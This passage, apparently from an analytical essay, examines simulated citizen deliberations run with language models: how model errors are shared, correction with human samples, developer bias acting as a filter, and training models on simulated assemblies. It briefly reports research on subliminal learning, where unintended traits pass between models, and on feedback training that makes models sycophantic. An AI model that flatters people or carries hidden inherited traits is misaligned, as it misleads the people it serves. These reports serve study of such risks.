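*m* − *h* = (*M* − *h*) + (*m* − *M*).

The left side is the model's total error. *M* − *h* is the error the models share, and *m* − *M* is this model's distance from the average. An organiser can calculate *m* − *M* without any human data, and it is the only part of the error that a swap reveals.

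The rerun of the Korean reactor poll shows how much the rest can matter. This table uses Jang and colleagues' published results for six models. The first two columns give the percentage who wanted to resume construction, excluding the undecided.

| Stage | Real panel | Average of the models | Shared error | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0 | 54.8 | −2.2 | 60.3 |
| After reading the summaries | 59.3 | 45.5 | −13.8 | 29.3 |
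| After the debate | 59.2 | 41.5 | −17.7 | 18.5 |
| After sealed monologues instead | 59.2 | 43.9 | −15.3 | 20.7 |

After the debate, for example, Claude-Haiku-5.5 was 22.3 points below the panel. Of these, 17.7 points were shared error, and the other 4.6 were the model's distance below the average model.

The range of the six models' answers shrank from 60 points to 19 over the debate, but their average moved much further from the panel. The models' average individual error barely changed, from 17.0 points in the first survey to 17.7 after the debate. At first, some models were too favourable to the reactors and others too hostile, so their errors largely cancelled out. By the end, all six were too hostile. An organiser with no human data would have seen the models converge, and would probably have felt reassured.

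The small opening error of −2.2 depends heavily on Qwen-3.8-flash's 89.0%. Without that model, the shared error is −9.0. The panel's own figure is also uncertain by at least 4 points as a measure of Korean opinion, because the panel was a sample of only 471 citizens. Three of the six models come from OpenAI, so one company has half the weight in the average. If each of the four developers gets equal weight instead, the shared error still grows from −1.4 in the first survey to about −20 after the debate.

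The shared error includes both the models' imprint and the effect of everything else the six runs had in common, such as thin personas and the researchers' short summaries, which may have favoured halting. Most of the growth came when the simulated participants read those summaries, before any of them had spoken.

Swapping one model for another can sometimes reveal an error without a human baseline. When Wali and Tayyab reran America in One Room with simulated voters, the voters became more hostile with one model and much less hostile with others, so at least one of those models must be wrong.

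In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) applied a similar split to a much broader set of questions. Six models answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real ones. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so swapping one model for another would have missed more than half of that variance.

About two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, the estimated difference between the two countries can still be right. For the same reason, disagreement among models was a better warning sign for differences between countries than for single-country figures. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly off by more than 10 points. Models disagreed more on a wrong estimate of a difference than on an acceptable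 one 87% of the time. The rate was 71% for single-country figures, and guessing would give 50%.

Disagreement between models can warn of a wrong estimate, but low disagreement doesn't guarantee a correct one. Among estimated differences with a clear verdict, 63.7% were wrong. After excluding the fifth on which the models disagreed most, 54.8% of the rest were still wrong.

### How alike the models are

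Swapping one model for another reveals more if the two differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put each of 100 open-ended requests to 25 models 50 times and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two models was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river. The researchers warn that combining models may add little real diversity.

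Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared these scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

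Neither team collected people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 newer models involved a river, but most people may also compare time to a river.

Studies of mistakes provide better evidence because the questions have correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

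That pattern seems to continue in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

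People's judgments are usually more independent of one another than language models' judgments are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why pupils had gone wrong in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than the two human raters did before resolving their disagreements, and more than any of the models agreed with the final human verdict.

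Shared mistakes also limit majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

Models may behave differently on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), different models answered a survey as security experts, and their answers showed no meaningful convergence. The Korean simulations also began 60 points apart. An organiser can't assume that models will answer a given question similarly, or that they will stay as far apart as they were at the start.

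The choice of replacement could matter more than the number of replacements. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges, but adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.8. Swapping a very different kind of model into a council might therefore reveal more than swapping in a competitor's best one. But a weaker model may disagree simply because it is worse.

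### Comparing with people

A comparison with real people measures both the shared error and the model's own. It doesn't show what caused the error, which could be thin personas or a poor briefing rather than the model. It also applies only to the questions that people answered.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's close match with human answers on some questions is weak evidence that it will match on others. It cites an attempt to replicate 156 published experiments with language models, in which the share of main results that a model reproduced could fall from 77% to 42% on sensitive subjects such as race and gender. A model that accurately predicts residents' views on parking might do much worse on homelessness.

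High accuracy can also hide errors that differ between groups. Suppose a model overstates support for the shelter by 3 points among homeowners and understates it by 3 points among tenants. If the two groups are the same size, the overall figure is right, but the gap between them is wrong by 6 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which predictions that were 90% accurate distorted a statistical relationship by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

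### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

If the council can afford to survey some residents, it can use their answers to correct the simulation as well as check it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a few real observations with many predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to simulated people, treating real participants as the gold standard and the model's predictions as information that may or may not help.

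The council surveys a random sample of residents and also simulates those same residents, along with a much larger number of others. If *H* is the real average in the sample, *S* the simulated average for the same people and *L* the simulated average for the large group, the corrected estimate is

*H* − *λ*(*S* − *L*),

where *λ* sets how much weight the simulation gets. At *λ* = 0 the council ignores the simulation. At *λ* = 1 the formula is the same as *L* + (*H* − *S*), the large simulation plus a correction for its average error in the sample.

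Say the council simulates 10,000 residents, and 70% support the shelter. It then surveys 100 real residents, of whom 52 support the shelter, compared with 66 of their simulated versions. The model overstated support in the sample by 14 points, so the fully corrected estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%.

Whether this improves on reporting 52% depends on how often the simulation got individuals right. The table compares a simulation that matched 80 of the 100 people with one that matched 60. The averages are the same in both cases.

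| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real residents only | 52% | ±9.8 |
| Full correction, 80 matches | 56% | ±8.4 |
| Full correction, 60 matches | 56% | ±12.1 |
| Best *λ* (0.65), 80 matches | 54.6% | ±7.7 |
| Best *λ* (0.21), 60 matches | 52.8% | ±9.6 |

With the worse simulation, full correction is less precise than using no simulation. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing *λ* from the data, so that a poor simulation gets little weight.

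The method requires no assumption about how accurate the model is or which way it leans. In large samples, it removes the shared error as well as the model's own. But the surveyed residents must come from the same population as the simulated ones, or the council must reweight them to match. A survey of a hundred volunteers at the school gate, for example, would correct the simulation towards the opinions of parents. The model must also not have learned from the answers used to correct it, and the sample must be large enough to estimate the error reliably.

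The gains have been small so far. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% in one survey and 1.5% in another. The best value of *λ* was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of the 133 in the second, so the simulation added nothing on those questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan got reductions of around 11% by also moving respondents from questions that the model handled well to those it handled badly, which a council with one question about one shelter can't do.

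The council might be able to use human data from elsewhere. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for five others. The typical error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions instead raised it to 24.6. Polls from other towns could therefore help the council if they covered something very close to its own proposal, but a general correction for a model's left-leaning bias probably wouldn't.

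Correcting the simulation costs more when it includes deliberation. A survey of residents can correct its estimate of what the town thinks today, but the council needs residents who have spent a weekend in discussion to correct its estimate of what the town would think afterward. People in the same group also influence one another, so a hundred residents in ten groups provide less information than a hundred surveyed separately. And the formula corrects only a percentage, not a transcript, so no value of *λ* can restore the old depot to the bus driver's speech if the model left it out.

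### Changing the bias on purpose

An organiser can test whether the model's opinion on shelters produced the result by changing that opinion and rerunning the meeting, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did when they fine-tuned a model on partisan answers. A swap or a comparison with people can't separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of something else about the model.

Suppose the council's model supports the shelter 70% of the time when it has no persona, and the simulated meetings end with 62% support. An engineer makes two more versions, with default support of 50% and 30%, and the same meetings end at 54% and 46%. Each 10-point change in the default moves the result by 4 points. The council still doesn't know which result is right, because the experiment doesn't show what an unbiased default would be. If the meetings had ended at 62% every time, the council would have learned,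 without surveying anybody, that the model's default support for the shelter didn't affect the result between 30% and 70%.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to change a model's opinions without retraining it, by altering the output of selected internal components, called attention heads, while the model is running. This shifted the models' political answers in several languages. An organiser could use such a method to strengthen or weaken a bias in steps, but would also have to check that the change hadn't damaged the model's ability to play a character.

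A council would have to run the test on its own model. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, compared three open models with versions in which they had disabled the internal signal for refusing requests. All the models predicted real people's answers to a Taiwanese election survey, and the effect of disabling the signal differed greatly between model families.

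The organiser also has to guess which bias to change. The Korean debates, for example, sometimes ended far from the model's default view. An organiser who changed only that view might have found little effect and wrongly concluded that the model had left no imprint.

### When there is no human baseline

The council can find out what residents would decide after a month of study by paying some of them to study for a month. It can't run a similar test of what they would decide under the conditions Yudkowsky proposed, in which they knew every relevant fact, reasoned without mistakes and had grown up farther together. Nobody has held that deliberation, so *h* is missing from the equation, and using more models can't supply it. *H* is missing from the correction formula for the same reason.

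Checking the simulation on ordinary opinions first is a poor substitute. In the Korean rerun, that check would have shown a shared error of about 2 points, but the error was nearly 18 points by the end of a short debate. An idealised deliberation would involve far more reading and argument, giving the models more chances to make the same errors.

Swapping models and changing their biases are still worthwhile because they can discredit a result. If five models give five different accounts of what an ideally informed town would want, at least four are wrong. Agreement among all five wouldn't show that they are right, since they could share an error.

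The council could also ask the people represented whether they accept what the model said for them. Leike included a version of this among his measures of success. For the shelter meeting, the real bus driver could list the points he would want made before reading the model's speech, so that it can't influence him. Comparing his list with the speech would show that the speech left out the depot. He could then read several speeches in random order, one written for him and the others for residents of similar age and background. If he can't pick out his own, the model has probably represented a type of person rather than him.

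A person's approval of his simulated speech would be weaker evidence than his objections. People may gladly accept a more eloquent and reasonable version of themselves, and a persuasive speech could change his mind as he reads it. Asking him again two weeks later would help with the second problem.

Even the real bus driver's objections are hard to interpret when the simulated one is idealised. The simulated driver is supposed to know things that the real one doesn't, so the real one might reject a conclusion that he would accept if he understood the reasons. The council could test those reasons one at a time. Suppose the simulated driver dropped his opposition on learning that a warden would be on duty all night. The council could tell some real opponents about the warden, tell others something irrelevant, and compare how many in each group change their minds.

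This gives a human baseline for one step of the simulated reasoning. If real opponents are unmoved by the warden, the council has good reason to distrust everything the simulated opponent concluded afterwards. If they are persuaded, the council can try the next step on them, and perhaps a few more. But by the fiftieth step the simulated bus driver may hold beliefs that no living person has reached, leaving the council with nobody to ask.

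## When the developer's influence is a filter and when it is a defect

When the bus driver calls homeless people vermin at a real meeting, the chair can stop him. The chair means to do it, the council's rules forbid abuse, everyone in the room sees it happen, and the bus driver can complain afterwards. A developer whose model tones down his simulated speech could claim to be doing the same job. The comparison suggests four questions about any influence a developer has on a simulated deliberation:

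- Did somebody intend it?
- Does it remove only what a stated rule excludes?
- Does the developer disclose it to the people represented?
- Can those people contest it?

The fact that a developer intended an influence does little by itself to justify it. If a company secretly tuned its model to favour lower taxes on itself, the intent would make the influence worse.

### A softened speech, a milder Republican and a halted reactor

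| | Softened speech for a cruel position | Republicans who moderate in a debate | Reactor panel that tips toward halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended? | Largely | Probably not | No sign of it |
| Removes only what a stated rule excludes? | No, though a rule covers the abuse | No, though a rule on accuracy could cover some of it | No rule applies |
| Disclosed? | In general terms | Only by outside researchers | Only by outside researchers |
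| Contestable? | Partly, through the organiser's instructions | Hardly | Hardly |

The developer's influence is easiest to defend as a filter when it softens characters' speech, because developers say openly that they discourage hate, and a council can ask for franker characters. But the filter seems to affect more than cruelty. In the role-playing test by Yi and colleagues, quality dropped most from flawed but good characters to egoists, and only slightly further from egoists to villains. If safety training caused the drop, most of its effect was already present for characters who were selfish but not malicious, and no published rule excludes a resident who simply puts his own street first.

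A developer could reply that the same model also talks to teenagers and to people who want help harassing someone, so it is reasonable for it to be a little too cautious. That justifies removing "vermin", but not the mention of the old depot. The model could also mark where it left out abuse, so the councillor would know there was contempt to discount.

A rule on accuracy could justify some of the movement in the partisan debates, for example if a simulated Republican stops denying that humans affect the climate, but not making him worry less about illegal immigration. Deliberate policy probably isn't the cause, because Bandaru and colleagues found the Republican shift in models from different companies, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They suggest that the models' architecture or training may be responsible.

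Real deliberation may make people more moderate, but a model can push simulated people in the same direction without deliberation. Republicans at America in One Room became much less keen on cutting refugee numbers, so milder simulated Republicans might be a sign of successful deliberation. But Wali and Tayyab found that none of their five models changed opinions as the real voters did, and that the failures were concentrated on questions tied to people's identity. Taubenfeld and colleagues' simulated partisans also moderated with nobody arguing the other side, and fine-tuning the model changed where they ended up.

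The defence hardly fits the reactor panel. Finishing the reactors was a respectable option that the real panel recommended, and no developer has a rule against it. An organiser couldn't easily correct the tilt by inviting more supporters. In their other debates, Jang and colleagues set up some groups with only supporters of one position, some with only supporters of the other, and some split evenly. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended with similar results, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody in the group had held at the start.

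The thin profiles and the researchers' short summaries, rather than the developers, could explain some of the tilt, but an accident in the set-up isn't a filter either. If halting was the wiser choice, the organiser should present it as the model's advice, not as the judgement of a simulated public.

### An assembly that never met

A tilt in one simulated meeting affects one decision, but if a developer trains a model on the result, the tilt can affect every conversation that model has. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training on a small scale in *Utility Engineering*.

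They began by having 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and a gift of $500,000. In their method, each outcome *x* has a value that varies around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If *x* has a mean 1 point higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* 84% of the time. The more capable the model, the better such values predicted its choices. Some of the values were disturbing: GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

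The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly so that they could replace a model's preferences with the assembly's. For each question, the program drew six profiles from 2023 US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and made each person a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, leaving no independents. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B played all six. Its instructions said that Democrats should not be far left, but for Republicans they said "do not assume moderate ideologies". This pushed Democrats toward the centre and Republicans away from it. The researchers may have been correcting for a model that makes Republicans too mild, but they guessed at the correction.

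The six citizens each voted for one of two outcomes without speaking to one another, so this was a simulated poll. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 of the questions. As in a base model's training, the penalty was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the split in the data, in this case the six citizens' votes. If four of the six chose the first outcome, training pushed the small model toward choosing it 67% of the time. A second penalty discouraged changes in how the model processed ordinary text.

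The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of 2,550 test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Its political bias also looked smaller on a chart that placed models beside American politicians.

Both results deserve somewhat less weight for two reasons. The questions all came from the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model was mostly comparing familiar outcomes in the test. Llama 3.3 70B also simulated the politicians on the chart as well as the citizens, so the same model produced both the target and the reference points used to measure the result.

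The 90.6% also suggests that the simulated citizens were seldom closely divided. If every question split the underlying population 60/40, a model that always picked the more popular outcome would match the majority of six randomly chosen citizens only about 75% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the agreement is natural, since nearly everyone would prefer, for example, a gift to an asteroid strike, but an assembly is most useful on questions that divide people.

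The trained model learned its values from simulated Americans. The census supplied their mix of ages, jobs and incomes, and the researchers supplied the party split and the party descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B generated their opinions, and no real American answered a question. The 90.6% therefore measures how well one Meta model copied another Meta model's simulation of public opinion.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing their instructions, which is more than most developers disclose. But the people represented could not contest the votes. A company could also keep changing the party instructions and retraining until it liked the result. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries was meant to prevent this kind of steering.

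### What later work says about the method

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) compared simulated people with real ones on a similar task in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They gave models from three families the profiles of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians, and had the models choose between the same pairs of policies as the real people. Across the Chilean tests, the simulated person's choice matched the real person's 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. On a smaller set of Chilean choices, the models scored 53% to 61%, while a ranking of policies by popularity scored 68%.

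The simulated people were also far too alike. In the researchers' main comparisons, which mapped everyone's choices onto a two-dimensional space, the variance among simulated people was 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real people. Reversing the order of the two policies changed 12% to 31% of choices.

Each profile placed a person on a numbered left-right scale, and small changes in how the scale was labelled had a large effect. With numbers alone, one Qwen model got the Chilean divide backwards. The simulated left and right differed across policies in a pattern that correlated at about −0.44 with the pattern among real people. Labelling the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to about 0.41, but the simulated Chileans became even more alike. A simulated public can therefore have believable political camps and still lack most of the real variety. The study used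 different models and countries, so it can't show how wrong Mazeika's assembly was, but it is a good reason to check the six votes before trusting them.

The trained preferences also might not last outside the test. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured five models' values while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The five included the two Llama models that Mazeika's team had used for the assembly and the training. The broad order of preferences stayed the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that matches the assembly when it answers bare questions might therefore not match it when it writes a newspaper column.

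Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give a reason to worry less. They found consistent preferences in seven newer models, then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time. This suggests that the measured preferences don't motivate effort, though they could still affect advice or votes.

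Training on another model's output might also pass on traits that nobody was trying to teach. In one well-known demonstration of this "subliminal learning", researchers tell a model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes favours cats too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same original, but can also happen between models with different originals if the training questions are broad enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources. In the assembly's case, the small model certainly learned the simulated votes, but it is only possible that it also picked up unintended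 traits.

### Rewarding agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated conversations instead of solitary votes. In each conversation, two copies of Qwen3 14B took opposing roles, such as cutting costs and improving quality, and argued over one of 1,100 dilemmas written by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5, with an automatic 0 if they hadn't agreed within seven turns. The score measured "Collective Agency", a goal some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

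The training compared eight attempts at each dilemma. Suppose seven end in agreement and score 4, while one ends in deadlock and scores 0. The average is 3.5, so each agreement is 0.5 points above it and the deadlock is 3.5 points below. Training then discourages the deadlock seven times as strongly as it encourages each agreement.

Agreement rose from about 91% of negotiations to 97%, and came sooner. When replies were generated with some randomness, a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts over the original model's in 63% of comparisons. The researchers warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and that people should remain responsible for final decisions. Such a model might help a mediator suggest deals, but it would be a bad choice to play the shelter's neighbours. Its training gave no value to holding out, whatever the reason, so the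 council could mistake the resulting agreement for consent.

The developer intended and disclosed this influence. The reward changes how readily anyone gives up a position, including people with good reasons to keep it, so it differs from a filter, which removes certain positions.

Developers can reduce the problem by including real people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large set of AI judgements with a smaller set of human ones, much as a council could correct a simulated poll with a small survey. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trains on ratings from real people, balanced so that the group of raters resembles American adults. Its balanced versions of Llama 3.1 8B were better at following a constitution drawn up with public input than a version trained on all the raters, although a language model was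 again the judge.

Human feedback has its own faults. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic, and that people rewarded the sycophancy. Feedback from a representative panel could therefore still train a model to flatter everyone.

### One filter in a thousand towns

Suppose 1,000 towns each vote on a shelter, and true support is spread evenly between 30% and 70%. Without bias, about 500 shelters pass. If every town uses the same model, and it adds 4 points to support, another 100 pass that should have failed. If each town instead has its own human chair, and half the chairs add 4 points while the other half subtract 4, there are still about 100 wrong results, but roughly 50 go each way, so the number that pass stays near 500.

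The chairs make as many mistakes as the model, and a wrong result is bad for a town either way. But using the model gives its developer a power that no chair has. The developer can affect policy across the country without trying to, and perhaps without noticing.

Using models from many developers would help only if they erred in different directions. The six models in the reactor simulation came from four developers, and all six finished on the same side. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable. Trhlik and colleagues did find that companies' models differed on some subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people. The French, Chinese and Anthropic models leaned toward the Global South, while earlier research had reported the opposite bias in an OpenAI model. But all five models shifted toward the Global North when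 they answered without a writing task. Competition may therefore remove some biases but not others.

One advantage of a shared filter is that outsiders have only one thing to inspect. If researchers find that it weakens selfish but honest speakers, a single repair could help all 1,000 towns, whereas 1,000 different chairs would each need a separate complaint.

### Who should control the filter

One reason for public control is that a developer who sets the filter decides whose reasons count, and the people affected never chose that developer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the scattered choices of hired raters. About 1,000 Americans have already helped produce a 75-clause constitution for a model, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

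*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens keep drafting, testing and revising such a document. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the text preserves lasting disagreements. These labels could be very useful in a simulation. A ban on threats might count as settled, while the proper balance between a neighbour's need for quiet and a stranger's need for a bed would stay contested, and the model would not be allowed to favour either side. *Living constitutions* also warns that countries which write no constitution for their own models may end up with the norms of the leading AI companies by default.

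Its evidence that the process can resist sabotage comes from another simulation. There, it still worked when half the citizens were bad actors, as long as three-quarters of the deliberative body meant well. It is unclear whether a real body would meet that condition.

There are also serious arguments for leaving the filter with the developer. A company can repair a fault quickly, customers can leave, and courts and regulators know whom to hold responsible. Public control might in practice mean control by a government, which often has a stake in the outcome. For example, a council that wants the shelter shouldn't also decide how angry its simulated opponents may sound. A majority could also use public control to silence a minority, and there is no single public to control a model used in fifty countries.

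But a developer is accountable only for influence that other people can see. Customers can't leave over a bias they don't know about, and the bus driver isn't even a customer. The argument for developer control therefore depends on the developer disclosing its influence, including test results showing how the model plays people it would normally disagree with, and on those people having some way to object.

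The developer could keep a narrow, published filter on threats and dangerous instructions, because it has to answer for those anyway. Residents could decide which preferences count toward the result, with both totals shown. Lazar and Manuali would go further and keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, using them to help people find information and hold leaders to account. That would limit the damage from a bad filter, but it wouldn't settle who sets the filter for the chatbots that inform voters.

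Neither kind of control helps with an influence that nobody has noticed. Citizens could have written an excellent constitution for all six models in the reactor simulation, and the panel might still have voted to halt construction, because no rule about nuclear power caused that result. The public or the company could order a repair only after somebody had compared the simulation with a real poll and found the gap. In a closed model, only the company could carry out the repair.
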